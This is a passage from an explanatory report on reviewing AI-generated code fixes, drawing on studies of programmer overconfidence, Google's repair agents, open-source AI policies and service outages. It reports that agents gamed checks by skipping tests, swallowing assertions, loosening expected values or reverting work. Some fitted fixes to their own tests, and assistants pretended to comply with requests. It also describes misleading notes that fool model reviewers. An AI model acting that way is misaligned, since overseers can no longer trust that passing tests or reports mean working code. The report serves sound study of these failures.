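People who rated their Python skills higher fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident, which is a problem for anyone debugging software beyond their ability.

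Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Catching a defect creates extra work, because someone who notices the missing refund still has to correct the code and test it again. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the defects they missed.

People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. They gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel thorough. Even so, asking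 "Did I check this less carefully than usual?" before accepting a patch is probably more useful than asking "Am I sure?"

### Judging code by reading it

Most people judge a suggested fix at least partly by reading it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured how well programmers can judge very short pieces of code this way. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, read a series of small functions with assertions written by older OpenAI models and decided whether each assertion was correct. An assertion here is a line that states what must be true of a function's result.

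Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 either way. Experience and skill in Python didn't predict accuracy.

The worst result was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the right answer is `[1]`, but the incorrect assertion gave the answer as `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

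Participants took an average of 97 seconds to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to correctly reject one. They didn't have to repair anything, so these times are better evidence than the task times in *Looks Fine to Me* that noticing an error takes longer than missing it.

These figures also allow a rough separation of two weaknesses. A person may be unable to tell right from wrong, or may lean towards saying "right" when in doubt. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, gives each a number. Let H be the share of correct items that people accept, F the share of incorrect items that they accept, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

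ability to discriminate = z(H) − z(F)

lean = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where a negative lean means a tendency to accept. With H = 0.739 and F = 0.510, the ability is about 0.6, which is low, and the lean is about −0.3. Someone with the same ability and no lean would judge about 62% of both kinds correctly. Removing the lean would therefore raise the share of wrong assertions caught from 49% to 62%, at the cost of rejecting more correct ones. The other 38% would still get through, because people couldn't tell that they were wrong.

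The calculation pools people and functions that differed a lot. For one function, 82% of participants rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one, so they tended to reject assertions rather than accept them. The experiment also didn't include assertions written by people, so it can't show whether programmers are more willing to accept a machine's work than a person's.

Approving a patch after only reading it adds little evidence that the patch is right. Suppose 60% of the patches somebody receives are right, and that they judge patches as well as these programmers judged assertions. Their approval then multiplies the odds that a patch is right by only 0.739/0.510, or about 1.4, which raises the chance from 60% to about 68%. In the earlier example, which also started at 60%, passing a set of targeted tests raised the chance to 94%.

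#### Explanations that raise confidence

Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Exact comments gave no significant improvement over having none. Vague comments, which left out part of what the assertion required, made people less accurate than exact ones did. Accuracy was 54.3% with a vague comment and 62.7% with no comment, yet average confidence was higher with the vague comment (4.25 against 3.99). A loose summary of a patch could plausibly have the same effect, because it gives the reader something easy to agree with.

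Some programmers use the model's explanation as their only check, according to earlier research cited in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also examined conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found 450 in which a user's request assumed an ability that the assistant didn't have, such as running code or opening a web page. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and in some it pretended to comply.

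Someone who believes the model has run the tests has good reason to trust its patch more, if it did run them. Coding agents in late 2026 can usually run tests, but it is still worth checking the agent's log for the test command and its output.

### How a visible failure changes behaviour

Beginners can often repair wrong code once they know it is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students on an introductory C programming course. The students wrote prompts, and GPT-4o mini wrote the code. When that code was correct, the teaching software usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. The instructors had warned the students to expect mistakes, and the software ran tests and showed any that failed.

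The student's first edit or new prompt worked 89.9% of the time in sessions that began with a planted bug, and 51.2% of the time in sessions that began with the model's own mistake. The researchers don't conclude that planted bugs are easier in themselves, because those bugs always started from a correct solution, while the model's mistakes often came from a misunderstood task. The planted bugs were also small, and students who repaired one by editing changed a median of four characters.

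These students had a warning and a failing test, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed the bugs unprompted. But the results show that lacking any sign of a bug can be the main obstacle, even for people with little skill. Unlike these students, someone whose error message has just disappeared has lost the only sign that something was wrong.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a visible failure did not make participants more likely overall to fix later silent defects. They fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

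This suggests that a single good result can be enough to make people stop being vigilant, but the 11 cases came from six people. The 12 of 24 isn't much better than the overall rate, so the contrast depends mostly on that one very low figure. The researchers call it suggestive, and it matches what one of the 12 people they had interviewed beforehand said about AI: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

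Feedback had a larger effect. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checking about as often as before (in about 92% of cases before the feedback and 91% after), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Every participant received the feedback, so some of the gain may come from practice. One participant decided that there might be "a trap in the questions", which people rarely suspect at work. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

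### Working with a partner and on real projects

If people overtrust machines specifically, we would expect them to question a human partner more than an AI one. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports an approximate test of this at Saarland University. Nineteen students had 45 minutes to add functions to a small password manager. Twelve worked in six pairs without AI, and seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot.

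The researchers identified every episode in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and classified how it ended. They found 210 episodes among the six human pairs and 126 among the seven Copilot users. They classified an episode as ending in trust if the person accepted a contribution without fully understanding it. The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as large with Copilot as in the human pairs.

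Nobody counted how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so this doesn't measure error. The two situations also differed in more than the source of the advice, because a pair can ask each other quick questions, while this early version of Copilot mostly just offered code. About one in eight episodes with human partners ended because the pair got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot. Copilot's suggestions also reminded some students to save their changes to the database.

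In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers, half of them students, work on their own projects for an hour each. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and judged whether each showed a cognitive bias. They found at least one bias in 56.4% of the 808 actions that involved a language model. The paper's figures imply a rate of about 44% for the rest.

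The most common bias when developers used a model was a preference for immediate results, which accounted for 19.3% of those actions. One developer pasted in styling code that he wasn't sure would work, and it broke his page. A preference for automated suggestions, which includes automation bias, came second at 12.6%. Another developer copied a complete program from ChatGPT without reading it, and when it failed, he did the same with a second assistant.

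The percentages deserve little weight because the study's categories were so broad that thanking the model could count as a bias, and it had no independent measure of whether an action was a mistake. Developers later undid 29.8% of the model-related actions it labeled biased, almost the same as the 29.5% for all model-related actions. The individual cases are more useful. In one, a developer made the opposite error, dismissing a correct answer from ChatGPT after an earlier debugging suggestion had been bad.

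Professionals can also fail to use what they know. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Google's Gemini. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview.

Only two engineers caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that the code took a user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the model, after its fix, whether any security concerns remained. The two had started their careers at different stages of AI adoption, and career stage didn't predict who would notice the problem in this small group. One engineer said he was satisfied with his result for the study but wouldn't be "in actual job life".

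### Bias, lack of skill or saved effort

That remark suggests that much of this behaviour may be a reasonable decision to stop checking early, since checking takes time and a bug in a practice program harms nobody. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks felt low stakes and that a serious one would have prompted more checking. The data-labelling experiment also found that people corrected less when correcting took more effort.

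Saving effort explains quite well why participants used quick, generic checks, but not why they were so confident. A person who knowingly skips a check should regard the code as probably fine but untested, and should say so when asked. Participants reported high confidence that the code met every requirement. Saving effort may have been sensible given that belief, but the belief was wrong.

There is also good evidence that people accept wrong fixes because they lack skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, more skilled programmers caught more defects, and in nine of the 43 failures, someone had already produced the evidence that revealed the defect. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, most of the trouble came from people being unable to tell what was right from what was wrong. But the relevant skill seems to be narrower than general programming experience, since experience didn't predict accuracy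 in that experiment, and the engineers Bappy and colleagues studied didn't apply knowledge they had. The skill may mostly be choosing a test that could expose the likely mistake.

People tend to accept suggestions, but the evidence for a bias specific to automation is weaker than the frequent use of the term "automation bias" suggests. O'Brien and colleagues cite research from before language models in which spreadsheet users were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Merely seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident. People may therefore tend to accept any plausible output, whatever its source. The better evidence for a specific bias is that people who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer of its errors, but this is a correlation, so their attitudes may not have been the cause.

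Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, at random, while everybody judges the same defective code:

| What the experiment changes | If people trust AI too much | If people lack the skill | If people are saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person or a model as the author | They catch more under the person's name | No difference | No difference, if they expect equal quality |
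| Announce that the code contains a defect | They catch more | Little change | They catch more |
| Pay for each defect found | Little change | Little change | They catch more |
| Supply an input that reveals the defect | They catch more | They catch more, unless they can't interpret the result | They catch more |

None of the programming experiments in this section randomly varied the first three factors. Welter and colleagues changed the partner, but that also changed how many people were in the room and whether they could talk. The visible failures in *Looks Fine to Me* combined an announcement with evidence. The feedback between its two rounds was partly an announcement, and the improvement afterwards suggests many of the misses weren't due to a fixed lack of skill.

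Based on current evidence, people most likely accept wrong fixes for a combination of reasons. They do only a quick check because they expect the code to be right, they often can't tell that the check was irrelevant, and they count its result as support. The three explanations call for different remedies. Someone who is saving effort needs a reason to check, while someone who lacks the skill needs a better test or another person's help.

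### From planted defects to real debugging

Researchers plant defects so that they know the right answer and can measure how often developers accept something wrong. Studies of people's own projects are more realistic, but researchers can't measure this in them. The miss rates in experiments with planted defects depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 39% of the defects across all six tasks, but about 75% in the task about refunds and 8% in the one about class times.

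People would probably do better in real work, where they have more at stake, may have days instead of minutes, and will often use the program afterwards and see it misbehave. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that their short tasks and controlled agent don't reflect the scale of real development or the abilities of current agents, which might have found some of these defects.

However, users of a more reliable agent may be less careful than the people in the experiment. In the experiment, half of the agent's solutions that initially passed the supplied checks were defective, so suspicion was soon justified. If a good agent's fixes fail much less often, its users get long runs of correct results, and the experiment gives some reason to think that even one such result makes them less careful.

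The participants also had a written list of requirements, which a newcomer to an unfamiliar system usually lacks. Every silent defect broke a requirement on the list, so anyone could have found it by comparing the code with the list. The person who patched the heating controller to return 0 degrees had no written requirement that a missing reading must not look like a temperature, and they would have found nothing wrong even if they had carefully compared the patch with the bug report.

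## Review by a second person or a second model

A colleague who knew the building could have quickly told the person who patched the heating controller why 0 was a bad value to use for a lost sensor. Review is a chance to hear such objections before a patch goes in. It works best if the reviewer asks for things that would be hard to supply if the fix were wrong.

### What to ask of a fix

| What the reviewer asks for | Mistake it can catch | The Vendetect pull request |
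|---|---|---|
| A reproduction test that fails before the fix and passes after it | The patch doesn't cure the fault, or nobody ever reproduced it | A test that only looked for a crash would have passed. One that also expected known matches would have failed. |
| The cause, explained in the submitter's own words | Nobody checked the diagnosis | The explanation was Claude's. The submitter might not have known how deep the recursion went. |
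| A small change | Side effects that are hard to spot in a long patch | Claude rewrote a complex function. The real repair handled one kind of Git error. |
| A reason for each edited line | Stray edits and weakened tests | Every line of the new loop had the same reason, and it was false. |
| A reviewer who knows the component | Broken assumptions that aren't written in the code | The reviewer had written the function and knew its inputs kept the recursion shallow. |

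Vendetect's reviewer knew the component but found the problem only by running the patched program. Reviewers should therefore also run the patch on an input whose correct output they know, which takes minutes and doesn't require having written the code.

Asking the submitter to justify each line would have helped little here, because a coherent patch built on a false diagnosis has a consistent reason for every line. Asking them to explain the cause of the bug in their own words would probably have helped more, because they might have noticed that they couldn't say how they knew the explanation was true. Trail of Bits advises reviewers to check that a fix solves the actual problem and not a plausible-sounding one, and a fluent explanation from a model makes that harder to judge.

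Yin and colleagues offer some support for using a knowledgeable reviewer. They concluded that the people who reviewed incorrect operating-system fixes usually didn't know enough about the code. A sign-off rule, such as the disputed one at Amazon, helps only if the person signing has that knowledge. The best measurements, however, are of the reproduction test.

### How much a reproduction test is worth

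Google's Passerine agent repairs bugs reported inside the company and sends a human reviewer at most one patch per bug. The engineers who own the affected code strongly prefer patches that come with a reproduction test, because the test gives them more confidence in the fix. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that show how much confidence such a patch warrants.

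The agent made 20 attempts at each of 120 real bugs, and was asked for a fix and a test in the same patch. Each fix was then run against a test the agent never saw, which Google's developers had written for that bug.

| Patches | Share that passed the developers' test |
|---|---|
| All patches | 18% |
| Patches without a test | 14% |
| Patches with any test | 24% |
| The agent's test failed on the original code and passed on the agent's fix | 44% |
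| The same, and a model judged that the failure matched the bug report | 45% |
| The agent's test failed on the original code and passed on the developers' own fix | 77% |

The odds of a good fix were about 3.6 times as high when a test failed before the agent's fix and passed after it. Even so, 56% of the fixes with such a test failed the developers' test. In some cases the agent had misdiagnosed the bug or fitted the fix to its own test, so the fix passed that test even though both were wrong.

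The 77% figure is for tests that the developers' own fix also passed, and a reviewer can't check that before such a fix exists. Some of the increase probably comes from easier bugs, for which the agent gets both the test and the fix right. But the increase also suggests that it matters a lot whether the test expects the right behaviour. So it makes sense for a reviewer to read the test before the patch and ask whether the program should produce the result the test expects. Someone who knows the product may be able to answer that even if they can't follow the patch.

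These rates are probably low for late 2026. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and could take only 25 steps per attempt. The developers' tests may also have rejected some sound fixes that worked differently.

If a patch arrives without a test, the reviewer should usually ask for one before rejecting it. Often the agent had written a test and deleted it before finishing. In 77% of those cases it had treated the test as temporary, and in the other 23% it had failed to get the test working, which is more worrying. When the researchers automatically discarded every patch without a test, the share of bugs for which the system picked a good fix fell from 81% to 54%, counting only bugs with a good fix among the 20 attempts. The patches it picked were hardly any better (32% good, compared with 30%). People often leave tests out too. Only 39% of the fixes that Google's developers wrote in 2024 for null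 pointer errors (using a value that isn't there) included a change to a test.

### Why developers at Google turned fixes down

Google's FlowAgent automatically looks for a fix when a developer's change makes tests fail, before the change is merged into the shared code. It confirms that the tests pass and shows the developer the fix with a short summary of the cause. In *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026), three experienced developers judged its results on 195 failures from 37 teams. They considered 131 of the fixes (67%) correct, although they didn't own the code and may have misjudged some.

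Google turned the agent on across the company in October 2025. By the time of the study, it had tried to fix 781,874 changes and found a fix for 421,818. It posted a fix on only 295,508, mostly because developers had already moved on from the others. Developers opened the fix on 65,069 changes and applied it on 28,554, which is 44% of the changes where they opened a fix and just under 10% of those where the agent posted one.

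The remaining 90% weren't all errors. Developers never opened most of the suggestions. Some arrived after the developer had started a manual repair, and some developers read a correct fix and typed it in themselves, often to suit their own style. Ziftci and colleagues also describe bad fixes that had passed the tests:

- One told the test system to skip the failing test.
- One wrapped the test's assertion in code that caught the failure and discarded it.
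- One changed a test that expected exactly 2 messages to accept any number above 2, when the right number was 3.
- Some reverted the developer's own change, so the tests passed because the new work was gone.

A reviewer can easily find edits to tests by looking at the test files first, and can then ask for a separate reason for every change to an existing test. Sometimes there is a good reason, because a deliberate change in behaviour can make an old test wrong. FlowAgent's published prompt includes updating the values that tests expect as a possible part of a fix. Google is adding an automatic check for fixes that remove tests or undo the developer's change.

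Other bad fixes are harder for an outsider to reject. One developer, who had just written the change and knew what it was for, turned down a suggestion because "I didn't want to sort the list." A newcomer repairing someone else's program would see a sorted list and passing tests and have no particular reason to object.

### When there are more changes than reviewers can read

Everything on the reviewer's list takes time, and coding agents have increased the number of changes to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

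The company reached that point in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and their median size rose from 35 changed lines to 61. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, mostly because each developer produced more and partly because more people contributed. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

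| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests with a commented review rose by roughly two-thirds (0.21 × 3.1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.7), so people were doing more of this work than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 9).

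A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the number of comments is an imperfect measure of attention. The researchers also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, and drew about 9% more comments, than others of similar size by the same author, so reviewers evidently checked at least some of them before approving.

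The company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so its experience may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI, and its results are less dramatic. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use throughout the period, and the rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest.

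### What reverts can and can't reveal

Although review became thinner at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is reassuring up to a point, because developers would have had to undo many of the extra changes if they had been breaking things in obvious ways.

However, a defect leads to a revert only if someone notices the problem, traces it to the right change, and chooses to undo that change instead of writing another fix. Roughly,

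share reverted = share defective × share of those noticed and traced × share of those undone.

Suppose 10% of changes are defective, people notice and trace half of those, and they revert a fifth of the ones they trace. Then 1% of all changes are reverted. If 20% are defective but people trace only a quarter of them, and still revert a fifth of those, the share reverted is also 1%. It is quite plausible that people would trace a smaller share of defects when fewer of them read the code. The Vendetect rewrite might never have led to a revert, since a user could easily have taken its empty report for a real result.

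Rapid growth can also hide a problem by making the revert rate look low. Most of this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer of them, but the calculation divides the reverts by this month's larger total.

He and colleagues also looked at repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. But bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that slower damage remains possible. The results could also mean that automated reviewers had taken over most of the useful checking, or that human reviewers hadn't been catching many defects in the first place.

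### What a model reviewer adds

Using a model to review code is one response to the shortage of human attention. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that a person then handled, and 13% to 23% let it comment by itself.

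Help with understanding is probably the safest of these uses for a newcomer, who can ask which callers a patch affects and then open the files. The evidence that models help people find serious defects is weaker. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues but did not find a greater number of severe ones. It suggests that the tool may draw reviewers' attention towards easier problems.

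A model reviewer may also repeat the author's mistake. If the same model wrote the patch, it is likely to accept the same wrong diagnosis, and even a different model will start from the same bug report and patch description. If 20 of 100 patches are wrong, a reviewer that misses 30% of them will approve six. If it misses 70% because it tends to make the same mistakes as the author, it will approve 14.

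tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports a test of this by Rodrigo Caridad of Greptile, under the headline that models are worse at reviewing their own code. He used 500 pull requests each from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and about 1,500 review comments as the answer key. Greptile sells automated code review, so it has an interest in the result. The model graders in 1Password's experiment also missed most copies of a counting error, but their reference answer contained it too.

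Reviewing the fix in a fresh conversation should help somewhat. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* instructions sensibly recommend writing a fix in the same session that found the bug, because the model still has its earlier reasoning available. But a review may need to check that reasoning. One of the Google developers liked having FlowAgent as a separate agent because "its context is fresh."

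#### Models check alarms and trust assurances

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied how reviewing models respond to notes from a static-analysis tool, a program that examines code without running it. They asked models to judge C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities, along with the repaired versions. Some notes were true. Others falsely said that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing. The model could have refuted every false note by reading the function.

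One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when it had true notes about the relevant lines, and 64% when it had false assurances. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False warnings did no comparable harm. The DeepSeek model correctly judged 79% of the repaired functions safe after a false warning, compared with 67% after true notes, because the warning prompted it to look for the check, which it found.

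Two of the first four configurations did about as well with false assurances as without them, but both tended to call most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. The study tested Chinese models from four companies, mostly with extended reasoning turned off, and gave them each function without the rest of its program. The leading American models might do better, particularly if they can search the whole codebase.

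The result matters for pull requests because their descriptions usually contain assurances, such as "the caller already validates this input". Liu and Gao cite an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions and other details, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. They also cite an experiment by Thornton in which misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models. An honest newcomer with a wrong diagnosis may write a description that is just as reassuring as a deliberately misleading one.

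The same asymmetry can affect the person who reads the model's review. In the *Level Up!* survey, 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on a pull request were valid. Checking protects them against false warnings, but when the model misses a defect, there is no comment to check.

### Remedies for over-reliance

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can rely on a tool's answer, for example by having them decide before they see it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but their experiment wasn't about code. Tests on people reviewing patches are hard to find. Liu and Gao's eight ways of presenting evidence included a version for models, in which the model commits to a verdict before it sees the notes, but they didn't select it for their final test.

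| Remedy | Who tried it on code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | Models | Not selected for the final test |
| Treat assurances as claims to verify | Models | Accuracy rose by 18 points at first, but the gain disappeared on new data |
| Check each claim in a separate request, then show which ones failed | Models | Accuracy rose by 12 points for one model; a second gained half as much, which may have been chance |
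| Show people how their earlier work did | People | Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more defects afterwards, but there was no comparison group |
| Add an explanation | People | No clear gain in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, and vague explanations did harm |

Separate checking is the best-supported method for models, and it is easy to copy. The person lists the claims in the pull request that would make the patch unsafe if false, then gives each one to a model in a new conversation, along with the code, and asks for the line that proves or refutes it. The person asks for an overall verdict only after these checks. In Liu and Gao's test on 300 new pairs of functions, this method did not worsen results when the notes were true.

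Before opening the patch, a human reviewer could apply cognitive forcing by reading the bug report and the original code, then writing down a likely cause and which outputs should change. For Vendetect, the reviewer would have written that the matches should stay the same. This is only a reasonable guess at how to adapt the method. Overloaded reviewers also don't have time for it, so it seems best to save it for changes where a mistake would cause serious problems.

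Liu and Gao summarise research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This suggests that a submitter can help the reviewer by making the fix easy to check, which they can do by including the command that reproduces the failure, with its output before and after the fix.

The review must also be able to stop the change. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from a gate that blocks it.

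### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects receive many patches from people who have never worked on their code, and several have written rules about AI. LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, lets contributors use any tool but holds them fully accountable for the result. They must read and review everything a model generated before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it during review. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions that they can fully understand, though it doesn't explicitly require everyone to understand every line.

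The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* are stricter on this point. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Maintainers may ask for a more detailed explanation to check that the contributor understands the code, and contributors should expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of it.

| | LLVM | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Review all of it and be able to answer questions | Understand and be able to defend all of it |
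| Explanation | Contributors should preferably write the description themselves | A detailed message on the problem and the solution, which a model may draft |
| Evidence for a bug fix | No fixed procedure in the AI policy; a machine-checked proof counts strongly in a patch's favour | Try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, verify the fix, and state what nobody could test |
| Agents acting alone | Banned without human approval, with one exception | An assistant must never send anything itself, and only a person can sign off |

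The kernel's procedure is more useful to someone debugging because it gives them steps to follow. The statement of what nobody could test is especially valuable because it shows the reviewer where the gaps in testing are. LLVM focuses more on the effort of review. Its main principle is that a change should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. It also forbids AI fixes for the easy issues it sets aside for beginners, and objects to contributors who simply pass a maintainer's feedback to a model.

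Vendetect's pull request would have tested the two projects' rules in different ways. The submitter could reproduce the crash, and it stopped after the patch, so the patch could have met the kernel's requirement for a verified fix if nobody looked at the output. Asking how deep the recursion went would have been a better test, and both projects expect contributors to be able to answer such questions. But a contributor can paste the question into a model and send back a fluent reply. A maintainer can make this harder by asking for an observation, such as the recursion depth logged during the failing run.

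QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, has a much stricter policy than LLVM but allows exceptions, according to *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (Kant, 2025). An outright ban on AI-generated code would spare maintainers from judging whether each contributor understands a patch, but it would also exclude good fixes and be hard to enforce against someone who doesn't disclose the tool. It also wouldn't affect a person who applies the model's fix only to their own copy.

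## Applying a fix to a live service

A mistaken patch to a live service can affect every customer at once, whereas a mistake in someone's own copy of a program usually harms only them. Test machines rarely reproduce the conditions of a live service, which carries more load and depends on services that other teams change. Its documentation is often out of date, and when it fails, the people repairing it are under pressure to restore it quickly.

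### A repair that failed after three months

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 is a useful comparison because AI seems to have had no part in it. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), many customers couldn't reach their email from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day. Castro (2026) reports in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* that Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as causes.

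Microsoft introduced the defect in July when, to fix an earlier problem, it updated Windows on the gateway servers that carry connections to Exchange Online, its email service. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread worldwide over several weeks without any problems and then ran for more than three months "without impact".

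The July code could cause lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, so other tasks have to wait. A machine with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them may have to wait. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the contention used up the servers' processing power and memory, and that it was worse on newer machines with more cores. Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines, which are normally a stricter test because they run out of capacity first, but this focus hid the defect.

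Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the failure. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have disrupted the service without the defect.

When a server stopped responding, automatic systems sent its traffic to the others. If total traffic stays the same and a share f of the servers is out, each remaining server carries

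1 / (1 − f)

times its usual load. With 14% of servers out, roughly the share missing beforehand, that is 1.16 times the usual load. With half of them out it is double, and with 80% out it is five times. Each failure therefore made the next one more likely, and within two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault made them ineffective. A test on one machine can't reproduce any of this, because the load on each server depends on how many others have failed.

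### How much a quiet period proves

More than three months without trouble is stronger evidence that a fix is good if the conditions that would expose a defect occur often.

Running without failures soon rules out defects that would appear often, but takes much longer to rule out rare ones. Suppose extra traffic arrives on one day in 30, servers are short on one day in 20, and the two are independent. Both then happen on about one day in 600. A defect that needs both has an 85% chance of staying hidden for 100 days, so someone who was 90% sure of the fix at the start should be only about 91% sure after 100 days without a failure. If the defect needed a condition that arises on one day in ten, its chance of staying hidden that long would be less than one in 30,000.

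The same reasoning applies to the original symptom. If a crash happens at random about once every T days, the chance of seeing none for t days, even if nobody has fixed anything, is

P(quiet | not fixed) = e^(−t/T).

A service that crashes about once a week has a 75% chance of running for two days without a crash even if the patch did nothing, but only a 5% chance of running for three weeks without one. A reasonable rule is to wait about three times the usual gap between failures before treating the lack of crashes as evidence that the patch worked.

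Creating the difficult conditions is usually better than waiting for them. Engineers can take some servers offline, redirect another service's traffic to the rest, and run the test on the newest hardware in use. Microsoft's engineers could in principle have tested under the November conditions this way, although the right combination is much easier to identify afterwards than to choose in advance.

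### Amazon's retail incidents in March 2026

Outdated documentation contributed to an Amazon incident that involved AI, though Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI mattered. In early March 2026, some customers of Amazon's website and shopping app couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 people reported a problem to the outage tracker Downdetector, and that Amazon at the time blamed "a software code deployment". The failure lasted six hours and was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which takes the count from the Financial Times.

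Amazon says that the week's incidents were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, because its own systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

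The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many customers or systems. It gave "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of the factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

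The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, summarising the Financial Times, says junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained internal documents in which the executive in charge promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

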